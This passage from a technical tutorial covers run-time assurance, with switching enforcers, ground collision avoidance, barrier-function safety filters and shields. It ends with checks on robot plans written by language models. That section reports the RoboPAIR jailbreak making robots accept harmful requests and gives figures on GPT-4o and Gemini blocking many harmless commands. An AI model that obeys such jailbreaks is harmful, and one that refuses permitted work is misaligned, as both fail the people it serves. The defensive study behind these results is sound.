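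The designer has to define two boundaries. The outer boundary, called the predefined bounds, encloses the states that count as safe. The trigger threshold lies inside it, and the monitor activates the recovery function when the aircraft crosses this threshold. If the recovery succeeds, the complex function may take over again. If not, the recovery function can keep the aircraft between the two boundaries indefinitely. The enforcer fails only if the aircraft crosses the outer boundary.

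The standard also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 15 metres per second, but its recovery function can land the drone safely only in winds of up to 10. The coverage ends at 10, and the designer must ensure that nobody relies on the system in stronger winds.

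Other requirements concern the switch itself. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The recovery output must be available when the monitor selects it, and switching between sources must not cause a harmful jolt. Designers are also advised, but not required, to prevent chattering, keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, and avoid using run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function. Even a good enforcer sometimes fails, so a primary controller that needs intervention ten times as often will cause about ten times as many accidents.

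An aircraft may need several recovery functions, for instance to avoid the ground, other aircraft and closed airspace. F3269 requires a priority scheme for choosing among them. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. It might climb to avoid a hill and so enter closed airspace. A single system that accounts for all the dangers together could find a better path, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

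### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, told the student three times to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

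Auto GCAS is a Simplex enforcer whose primary controller is usually the pilot. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, it takes control. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and it returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

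A simplified calculation shows when it has to act. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and pulls up at a constant speed v and load factor n, the height it loses is

(v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots (206 metres per second) in a 45° dive, a 5 g pull-up takes about 305 metres. If the aircraft first has to roll for a second, it loses another 146 metres.

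An automatic pull-up during a deliberate low pass would interfere with the mission, so the designers had to find out how late it could start. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers measured the timing as "time available", which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the 45° dive, the aircraft descends about 218 metres in 1.5 seconds. Without a roll or a buffer, the system would therefore have to start pulling up between about 520 and 305 metres above the ground.

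The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. During development, one pilot explained that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection altogether. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. It also does not activate if equipment it depends on has failed, because a faulty motion sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, so the limit is hard only when the pilot is unable to override it, such as when unconscious.

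Auto GCAS had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023 (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*). This is strong evidence that switching works outside the laboratory, although the count leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. That would be far too low for a civil airliner's only flight control system, but Auto GCAS needs to act only when the pilot has failed to.

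The F-35 has had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2019, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to add it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, Israel's defence ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install such a system in its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

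### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new control software. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2023 they flew simulated dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

Here the human was the backup controller. Kerianne Hobbs, lead author on the run-time assurance tutorial, told Castrejon that an envelope monitor sets a "sandbox" with tighter limits than the aircraft's real capabilities, such as a lower maximum speed. The agent can fly as it likes inside the sandbox, but if the aircraft leaves it, the system switches control to a pilot on board, who recovers the aircraft.

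The gap between the sandbox and the aircraft's real limits gives the pilot time to react. If the pilot needs one second to take over, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second travels 200 metres in that time. A verified automatic backup would need a smaller gap, but an experienced pilot can handle situations that the designers did not foresee.

This protection let the developers change the agents quickly. DARPA reported changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. Those flights give little evidence of how the agents would behave without a monitor, because 21 are too few to reveal rare errors. The sandbox covered only some of the dangers, and Hobbs hoped to add geofencing to keep the aircraft inside a specified area.

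### When stopping is not safe

Every backup controller needs a safe state or path to bring the system to. A press can stop within a fraction of a second and stay still for as long as necessary. An aeroplane needs to keep moving, so its backup might fly in circles at a safe height. This is safe only until fuel runs low, so someone also has to plan the landing. A spacecraft's backup might enter an orbit that stays clear of other craft.

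A milder action is sometimes enough. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle whose steering network was trained only on afternoon images. When the vehicle ran in midday light, the monitor slowed or stopped it depending on how far it was likely to stray from its line. The designers tried to minimize full stops.

Stopping is usually safe for one driverless car on a quiet street, but it can be harmful if many cars stop together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut in San Francisco that left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but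 so many requested confirmation at once that they created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. If 30 evenly spaced requests arrived each minute, the same workers would have no queue. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem, because it only appears when a single cause affects the whole fleet.

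Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces unnecessary stops but relies more on each car's decisions at the junction. A fleet also needs a limit on how many cars can wait for help at once, and a way to clear them from the road if the number exceeds that limit.

#### The Iberian blackout

The usual safe state for a power station is disconnected from the grid. If the voltage rises too high, protection systems disconnect the generator before the voltage damages its equipment. On 28 April 2025, such disconnections contributed to the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal.

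According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the voltage in Spain was rising shortly after 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Other plants followed, and within about 20 seconds the grid had lost around 2,000 megawatts. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants until the grid collapsed.

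The investigators also found that some plants had disconnected too early. The voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer was about 418 kilovolts, well below the permitted maximum of 435. A disconnection setpoint that seems cautious to a plant's owner can endanger the rest of the grid.

One such setpoint can start a cascade. In a simplified example, four plants each hold the grid voltage down by 4 kilovolts, and the grid is at 434 kilovolts. Their protection trips at 433, 436, 440 and 444 kilovolts. The first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 438, which trips the second. The voltage then rises to 442, 446 and 450 as the other three disconnect. If the first plant's setpoint had been 436, none of them would have tripped.

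Setting plants to disconnect later would not alone have removed the cause of the rising voltage, and it could have exposed equipment to damage. Grid operators also need plants that actively control voltage, and rules that require generators to stay connected through disturbances of a stated size and duration. Each plant's protection then has to be compatible with the safe state of the whole grid.

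### Fail-operational design

When a fault occurs, a fail-safe system gives up its normal function and goes to a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential functions after a fault, at least until it can reach a safe state. F3269 makes a similar distinction between "fail safe" and "fail functional" recovery. A press can be fail-safe, but an airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft must stay controllable until it lands.

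If a driverless car's main steering computer fails on a motorway, the car may need to steer for another ten seconds to reach the hard shoulder. The backup controller needs its own power supply, computer and connection to the steering, since otherwise the fault that disabled the main system could disable the backup too. It also needs enough working sensors to find the shoulder.

The risk depends heavily on how long the car runs on its backup. Suppose the main system and the backup each fail independently once in 10,000 hours. If the car reaches the shoulder within ten seconds of the first failure, the chance that the backup also fails in that time is about one in 3.6 million. If the car keeps driving for an hour, the chance rises to about one in 10,000. The enforcer must therefore also limit how long the car may continue on its backup.

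## Changing a command as little as possible

A switching enforcer can choose only between the primary controller's command and the backup's. The vehicle in the running example therefore doesn't brake until it is 3.6 metres from the obstacle, and then it brakes fully, perhaps with chattering. A safety filter can instead adjust the primary controller's command only as far as safety requires. It can do this by limiting how fast the system uses up its safety margin, or by planning an escape at every step.

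### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function builds on the function h from Nagumo's condition, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Nagumo's condition restricts h only on the boundary, but a barrier filter also limits how fast h may fall inside the set:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a constant rate γ times h. The condition allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary. h is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one available command that meets this condition.

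At each step the filter looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the primary controller's proposal uₚ:

minimise ½(u − uₚ)²
subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)), with u within the actuator limits

If the command enters the system's equations linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

Hess and colleagues apply it to the vehicle with h = d − v²/10 and α(h) = 2h. When the vehicle brakes at a rate b, h changes at the rate −v + vb/5, so the condition becomes

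b ≥ 5 − 10h/v

When the vehicle is 8 metres away and moving at 6 metres per second, h is 4.4 and the right side is −2.3, so the filter requires no braking and the vehicle could accelerate a little. The filter begins to intervene at 6.6 metres, where h is 3 and the right side reaches zero. If the vehicle were still moving at 6 metres per second when it was 5 metres away, the filter would require braking of at least 2.7 metres per second squared. It would raise proposed braking of 1 to 2.7 and leave proposed braking of 4 unchanged.

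### Early and gentle or late and hard

The rate γ determines when the filter steps in. At speed v it starts to brake at a distance of v²/10 + v/γ. For a vehicle that approaches at 6 metres per second and whose primary controller never brakes, this gives:

| Enforcer | Braking begins | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, γ = 1 | 9.6 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| Filter, γ = 2 | 6.6 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| Filter, γ = 5 | 4.8 m | 4.9 m/s² |
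| Switching | 3.6 m | 5.0 m/s² |

A low rate gives a smoother ride, but it overrides the primary controller even when that controller would have braked in time. The vehicle then creeps over the last stretch because its permitted speed shrinks with the remaining distance.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, tuned this trade-off on a real electric motor at Bosch. Their filter keeps the motor's currents within limits and works in discrete steps:

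h(next) ≥ (1 − s) × h(now)

With s = 1, the motor may use up its whole margin in one step, and with s = 0.2 it may use at most a fifth of it. When the team suddenly changed the requested voltage, lower values of s produced earlier and smoother corrections.

The motor needs a new command every 150 microseconds, which leaves hardly any time for optimisation. The team therefore solved the quadratic program in advance for all states and commands. The solution has 127 regions, each with a simple formula, so the computer only has to find the right region and apply its formula. This took between 14.5 and 23.7 microseconds on average, depending on s, and can never take more than 28.04. The model had only two state variables, and such tables can grow quickly when there are more.

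A filter can change commands less without allowing more violations. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested learned filters on a simulated car. Without a filter, the car avoided collisions in 41% of runs. A barrier filter changed the steering commands by 45% less on average than a filter that switched at the last moment, and kept the car safe about as often. With a different training method, the reduction was 13%.

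### Predictive safety filters

A barrier filter needs a formula for h, which can be hard to find. A predictive safety filter needs only a model of the system and a terminal safe set, a small set of states in which the system can certainly stay, such as standstill. It accepts a command only if a feasible trajectory to that set follows it. In the version given by Wabersich and colleagues, the filter solves this problem at every step:

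minimise |u₀ − uₚ|
subject to
x₀ = the current state
xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1
xᵢ within the state limits and uᵢ within the actuator limits
x_N in the terminal safe set

The filter plans N actions but carries out only the first, u₀, and then plans again. The system must always be able to reach the terminal set, but it never has to go there. If the model is exact and the filter has a feasible plan now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can drop the first action and add one at the end that keeps the system in the terminal set. A filter that starts with a feasible plan will therefore always have one.

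For the vehicle, Hess and colleagues use 30 steps of 0.05 seconds and require it to be at rest by the end. The result closely resembles switching, with full braking from about 3.6 metres, although nobody gave the filter the formula v²/10. However, the brakes can reduce speed by at most 7.5 metres per second within this 1.5-second horizon, so a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second has no feasible plan even if the obstacle is 100 metres away. Stopping from that speed would take at least 40 steps.

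Wabersich and colleagues compared the methods on their simulated pendulum by adding up the differences between the proposed and applied commands. A predictive filter with 20 steps changed the commands least, and one with two steps changed them most. Predictive filtering needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the switching and barrier filters. A shorter horizon reduces the computation but, as with the vehicle, leaves fewer states from which a plan exists.

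Even the 20-step filter fell some way short of a hypothetical filter that knew all future commands and intervened only in the first two seconds. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) tries to narrow this gap by learning how much later intervention each command will make necessary. The filter can then make a small correction early, even when the current command is permitted. The learned estimate only influences the choice among permitted commands, so an error in it can make the filter intervene more than it needs to but does not relax the limit.

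#### When the solver is late

In a simulated steering task, the Bosch team's filter with an 80-step plan took 5.95 milliseconds per step, well within the 50 available. For nonlinear systems, the computation time can vary from step to step, and Hess and colleagues list worst-case time and solver reliability as open problems.

A computer typically keeps applying the previous command while it calculates the next one. Suppose the last plan let the vehicle coast until it was 3.6 metres from the obstacle and then brake fully. If the next result arrives one step late, the vehicle coasts until 3.3 metres and hits the obstacle at 1.7 metres per second. The filter should instead brake according to its stored plan, just as a switching enforcer follows its stored plan when its backup finds no new path. A late result then causes some unnecessary braking but no collision.

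### When no command is permitted

In the running example, the filter always finds a permitted command because h was derived from the true strength of the brakes. This no longer holds if a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared. With γ = 2, the required braking reaches that limit when the vehicle is about 3.5 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 5 metres per second. The required braking then keeps rising, so no available command satisfies the condition. Even if the vehicle brakes as hard as the road allows, it hits the obstacle at about 2 metres per second. Switching at 3.6 metres led to a collision at 3.8 metres per second on the same road, so the filter's earlier braking reduced the impact speed but did not prevent the collision.

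The remedy is to define h for the weakest braking, which gives h = d − v²/6. At 6 metres per second, intervention then begins at a distance of 9 metres instead of 6.6, even on dry roads. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for systems that are only partly known. Margins for the unknown parameters require more from the actuators, and stronger actuators enlarge the set of states in which the problem has a solution.

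Two limits can also contradict each other. If the vehicle carries standing passengers and may not brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, but an obstacle requires braking at 2.7, no command satisfies both limits. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) found that a drone's two barrier constraints conflict only when an obstacle lies exactly in line with the rotors' thrust. The drone can leave such a position at once, but until it does, the filter has to relax one of the constraints.

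Engineers usually relax a constraint with a slack variable, an amount by which the system may violate the constraint at a heavy penalty. Wabersich and colleagues explain that with a large enough penalty, the slack stays at zero whenever the original problem has a solution. Once the slack is above zero, nothing guarantees that it will return to zero. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that a problem with slack variables always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe. Slack therefore turns a hard constraint into a soft one just when the constraint is needed, so it should be used for passenger comfort and not for the collision limit.

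It is better to rule out contradictions between constraints before the system runs. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which several barrier constraints always have a common solution, and *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) certifies this for some linear systems. Both include results that assume actuators without limits, but real actuators have limits. *Feasibility Evaluation of Quadratic Programs for Constrained Control* (2025) uses a simpler linear program to check quickly, during operation, whether any permitted command exists. If none does, an enforcer could call the backup controller, as long as the backup can still recover from that state.

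Backup barrier functions build the backup controller into the filter. They enlarge a small safe set by adding the states from which the backup controller can reach it without breaking a limit. The limit has to hold at every instant of the simulated manoeuvre, which makes infinitely many constraints, and a computer can check only some of them. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) works out when a finite number is enough. It also connects the method to filters that may raise the rate γ when no command would otherwise qualify. Raising γ leaves the limit as strict as before, because h is zero on the boundary and the rate makes no difference there, but it means the filter acts later and harder.

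### Limits that the command does not affect directly

If the barrier function is the distance itself, h = d, no command can immediately influence the condition, because the rate of change of h is −v, which does not include braking. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards.

High-order barrier functions deal with this by applying the condition twice. The first application requires γ₁d − v ≥ 0, which limits the speed in proportion to the distance. The second limits how fast this new margin may shrink, and here braking does appear:

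b ≥ (γ₁ + γ₂)v − γ₁γ₂d

With both rates equal to 2, the filter begins to brake when the distance to the obstacle in metres equals the speed in metres per second. At 6 metres per second, braking starts 6 metres away and requires at most 4.4 metres per second squared, which the brakes can supply. At 12 metres per second, braking starts 12 metres away, but the vehicle needs 14.4 metres to stop, so even with full braking it would hit the obstacle at 4.9 metres per second.

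The method finds a usable condition without computing the safe set, but the condition does not account for braking strength. The designer therefore has to choose lower rates, limit the speed or enforce the actuator limit separately. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) enforces the actuator limit separately for systems whose commands take effect late, which again raises the question of whether both constraints can hold together.

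### Gaps between checks

Checking only at intervals is a problem for a barrier filter, as it is for a switching enforcer. Suppose γ is 20 and the filter runs ten times a second. When the vehicle is 3.91 metres away and moving at 6 metres per second, h is 0.31 and may fall at up to 6.2 metres per second. It is falling at only 6, so the filter does nothing. At the next check, the vehicle is 3.31 metres away and can no longer stop in time.

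A rate of 10 or less would have been slow enough here. The more general solution is again to test the predicted next state, as the Bosch filter does. But h at the next state often depends nonlinearly on the command, and then the filter has to solve a harder problem than a quadratic program.

### Safe but stuck

Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar. The primary controller commands the robot to drive straight at the goal, and the filter removes the part of the command that points into the pillar. Nothing is left of the command, so the robot stays within its limit but stops in front of the pillar and never reaches the goal.

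Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that such resting points lie on the boundary of the safe set. Choosing a different h or α for the same safe set does not remove them. Some are harmless in practice, because the slightest sideways push frees the robot. Others attract the robot from a region around them. The team showed that, for one obstacle with an inward bend, attracting points exist with any stabilising primary controller.

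Filters can also make a system circle forever or drift away without bound. Mestres and colleagues show that suitable settings keep the movement bounded under mild assumptions, and rule out endless circling in systems with two state variables. The resting points are harder to deal with. One option is to add a planner that leads the robot around the pillar. The planner may not need to be verified, since the filter still checks every command.

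### Safe but unstable

The most serious of these problems is that a filter can keep its own constraint while another part of the state grows without limit. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, demonstrate this with a system of three variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂
ẋ₂ = u
ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The filter has to keep x₁ from becoming negative. The command u does not affect x₁ directly, so the filter uses a high-order barrier function, with rates of 2 and 3, which also keeps 2x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative. As a result, 3x₁ + x₂ can never be negative. Once x₃ is positive, it therefore grows at a rate at least equal to its own value. If it starts at 1, it passes 20,000 within ten seconds.

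Without the filter, the primary controller would have brought all three variables to rest. To lower x₃, it has to make 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while, which the filter prevents. A monitor that tracked only x₁ would not detect the problem.

For linear systems with one actuator, Choi and colleagues prove that behaviour is guaranteed to stay bounded only if the remaining variables settle by themselves. In the example, these variables would settle if the last term of the third equation were −x₃. As the example stands, they do not, so Choi and colleagues conclude that the designer must not use the filter.

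A second actuator can help prevent drift while a filter enforces a limit. In another simulation, a cart balances a pole that may lean by at most 60°. The plain filter kept the pole within the limit but made the cart drift away. Using both a horizontal force on the cart and a torque on the pole made it possible to add a stability condition to the quadratic program, which stopped the drift. In a version with drag and only one actuator, a specially designed controller also stopped the drift at a rate of 10, but not at a rate of 2.

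The extra condition can contradict the barrier constraint, and the proofs assume actuators of unlimited strength. Revisiting the hazard analysis also helps. A real cart's track has finite length, so the cart's position needs a limit too, and the engineers should compute the safe set for both limits together.

### Tests on real machines

*ORN-CBF* (2025) describes tests of a filter based on a learned barrier function, using a wheeled robot that drove through ten random arrangements of obstacles. The filter had been trained only on synthetic data and ran 200 times a second on the robot's own computer. The robot completed all ten courses with the filter, compared with seven for the best planner without one.

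*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which covers the same tests, reports that h sometimes became slightly negative, meaning the robot was outside the predicted safe set, where the guarantee does not apply. It hit nothing because the designers had added a margin around each obstacle. Ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and a gap of ten to seven would appear about one time in ten even if the filter had no effect.

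*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a harder test, in which a four-legged robot walked a 3-metre course with a slanted, slippery ramp. Without a filter, the robot consistently slid past the limit. It did no better with a plain barrier filter, which assumed that nothing would disturb the robot, so its calculations were correct only for a floor where the robot would not slip. With a filter that allowed for random disturbances, the robot stayed within the limit in four of five runs, though five runs are too few to give a good estimate of the true rate of violations.

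A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from completing its task. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested robot arms that had learned tasks from human demonstrations. In simulation, the unfiltered controller succeeded in 91% of attempts at three tasks but did not keep a safe distance from a moving object. With a barrier filter, success fell to 4%. The filter pushed the arm sideways into positions that the demonstrations had never covered, and the controller had not learned how to continue from there.

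Their own filter slows or stops the arm along its planned path. It can check the motion 1,000 times a second, and if a check fails, the arm follows the last stopping motion that passed. Its success rate in simulation was about 70%. On a real arm, in tasks that included feeding a person with a fork, the team reports results 37% better than with filters that change the path. Making the smallest change to each command therefore often disrupted the task more than stopping the arm completely.

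## Blocking unsafe choices in discrete decisions and language-model plans

A safety filter can adjust when and how hard to brake, but many decisions are discrete, such as whether to open a valve or whether a household robot should pick up a knife. For these decisions, a shield enforces constraints by blocking every action that could make a later violation unavoidable. It can also enforce rules about order and timing, such as how long a valve must stay open.

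### Computing a shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, whether or not the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A controller learns when to open the valve so that the system uses as little energy as possible.

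Engineers compute the shield in four steps:

1. They write the rule as a safety automaton, a set of states that records whatever the rule needs to know about the past. Here that is the valve's position and how long the valve has been there. Any violation leads to an error state.
2. They model the environment by listing what each action can do to the water level. With the valve open, the level can rise by up to 2 litres in a second. With it closed, the level can fall by up to 1.
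3. They combine the two into a game in which the controller chooses the valve position and the environment chooses the change in level. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. A computer solves the game backwards. It removes every state from which the environment can force an error whatever the controller does, and repeats this until nothing changes.

The remaining states form the winning region, the safe set of a discrete system. The shield allows an action only if the system stays in this region however the environment responds.

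Suppose the level is 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second. Another 2 litres would fill the tank, so the computer removes this state. It then removes the state with 96 litres and two seconds to go, because the level could be 98 a second later. Opening the valve at 94 litres can lead to exactly that state, so the shield blocks it. From 93 litres, the level can reach at most 99 before the valve may close again, so opening is still safe. Closing the valve can cost up to 3 litres, so the shield allows it only at 4 litres or more. In whole litres, the complete shield is:

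| Valve | Level | What the controller may do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least 3 s | 1 | Open it |
| Closed for at least 3 s | 2–93 | Either |
| Closed for at least 3 s | 94–99 | Keep it closed |
| Open for at least 3 s | 1–3 | Keep it open |
| Open for at least 3 s | 4–97 | Either |
| Open for at least 3 s | 98–99 | Close it |
| Moved less than 3 s ago | Any | Wait |

An enforcer that reacted only when the tank was nearly full would fail here. If the valve had opened a second before the level reached 98 litres, the enforcer would have to either let the tank overflow or break the three-second rule.

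Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, under the model, the action could lead to a violation that the controller cannot prevent.

As with the grids used in reachability analysis, the main obstacle is the number of states. A second tank of the same kind would raise it from about 600 to about 360,000. Rules about movement also add states, because the shield has to store recent positions. A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, involves four positions in a row. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) prove in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that the shield has to store three of them, and that three are enough because the next position is the fourth. With 100 possible positions, there are a million possible histories to cover instead of 100 million.

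If the full game is too large, the shield can look only a few steps ahead while the system runs. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety rules for 31 Atari video games and found that the best learned players violated most of them. Adding a shield with a limited look-ahead made these players the safest available at the time. However, a short look-ahead can miss danger that lies beyond it. With the tank at 94 litres, a two-second look-ahead would predict at most 98 litres and allow the valve to open, but the tank could overflow one second later. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, add that one such method has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer.

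### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions before it decides, a technique also known as action masking. A post-posed shield lets the controller decide first and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

Masking requires a controller that can take the list of safe actions into account, while correction works with any finished controller, even one that wasn't designed to use a shield. But the safe action that the shield substitutes may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the controller rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

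Neither kind of shield shows why it blocks an action. An operator would see only that the valve won't open at 94 litres. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) suggests turning shields into simpler forms such as decision trees, which people could follow more easily but which might block more actions than necessary.

### Training with the shield in place

Constrained reinforcement learning, the training with a cost budget described earlier, allows occasional overflows as long as the average stays within the budget. The controller also has to cause some overflows in training to learn that they are penalized. Könighofer and colleagues note that the method gives no safety guarantee during learning. A shield blocks unsafe actions from the first random trial, but someone has to model the environment beforehand. Constrained learning needs only a signal that a violation has occurred, so it is useful for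 harms that nobody can model well.

Alshiekh and colleagues compared controllers with and without a shield in four simulated tasks. In the grid and car tasks, violations also carried a penalty, which is a simpler method than a cost budget:

| Task | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid with walls, bombs or a moving opponent | Violations during training; a large penalty reduced the final reward | No violations; often faster learning |
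| Car driving around a block | Still crashing at the end of training | No crashes; faster learning |
| Submarine video game | Similar reward | Similar reward; no violations |
| Water tank | Found the best strategy | Found it much sooner |

The shields predictably prevented violations because they had accurate models of these small worlds. The rewards are more informative, since they show that enforcing safety did not reduce performance here. The controller learned faster partly because it learned about two actions from each correction, the one it proposed and the one the shield carried out.

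Adding a shield only after training works less well than training with one. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two approaches on tasks that included cruise control and an oil pump, and found that controllers trained with the shield performed better. A controller trained without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, which the shield then keeps interrupting. The robot arms in the previous section had a similar problem when a filter pushed them into positions they had never practised. A controller that sees only part of its surroundings also needs a shield to explore safely, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*.

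However, the controller can come to depend on the shield. If it receives the reward for the replacement action, training doesn't discourage it from proposing the unsafe one. Penalizing each correction does, but in one of the grid tasks it also led the robot to learn a longer path than necessary. Even with penalties, the trained controller may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

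### Limits on risk

In some environments every action carries a small risk, and a strict shield would block them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that calculates the probability of keeping the rule after each action and blocks the action if that probability is too low. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to a simulated agent on slippery ground next to lava, with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The threshold determines how far the agent has to stay from the lava.

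Risk accumulates over a run even when the risk of each action is limited. If the controller takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A very strict threshold keeps the total risk low but leaves the controller little freedom. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore compares shields by how safe they make the controller and by the share of actions they still allow.

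### Checking a language model's plan

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A language model turns a request into a plan of discrete actions, such as going to a room or picking up a bottle. A plan checker turns safety rules into temporal logic, the notation used earlier for limits over time, and tests the plan against them before the robot carries it out.

RoboGuard, a checker that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe, works as follows:

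1. The designer writes general rules in plain English, such as not to harm anyone.
2. A second language model reads these rules and the robot's current map, and writes formulas about particular places and objects. For example, G ¬goto(region_2) means "never go to region 2". This model does not see the user's request, so a manipulated request cannot influence it directly.
3. An ordinary program converts the formulas into an automaton and runs the plan through it.
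4. If the plan breaks a formula, the program replaces it with one that satisfies them all.

The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. RoboPAIR, the attack described earlier, made the unprotected robot accept harmful requests in 92.3% of simulated trials. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the checker's internal workings. It blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe ones, though ten is too few to rule out frequent false refusals.

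Other hazards are harder to catch. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, developed a checker called SafeGate and compared it with RoboGuard, another checker called SELP, and two language models working alone. In SafeGate, a language model lists possible hazards of a command, and a program matches them to templates that people have written. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or ask the user for more information. The results for 100 unsafe and 83 safe commands were:

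| Method | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |

"Blocked" here includes requests for more information. The language models working alone were safe mainly because they blocked so many orders, including harmless ones such as fetching a towel from a shelf.

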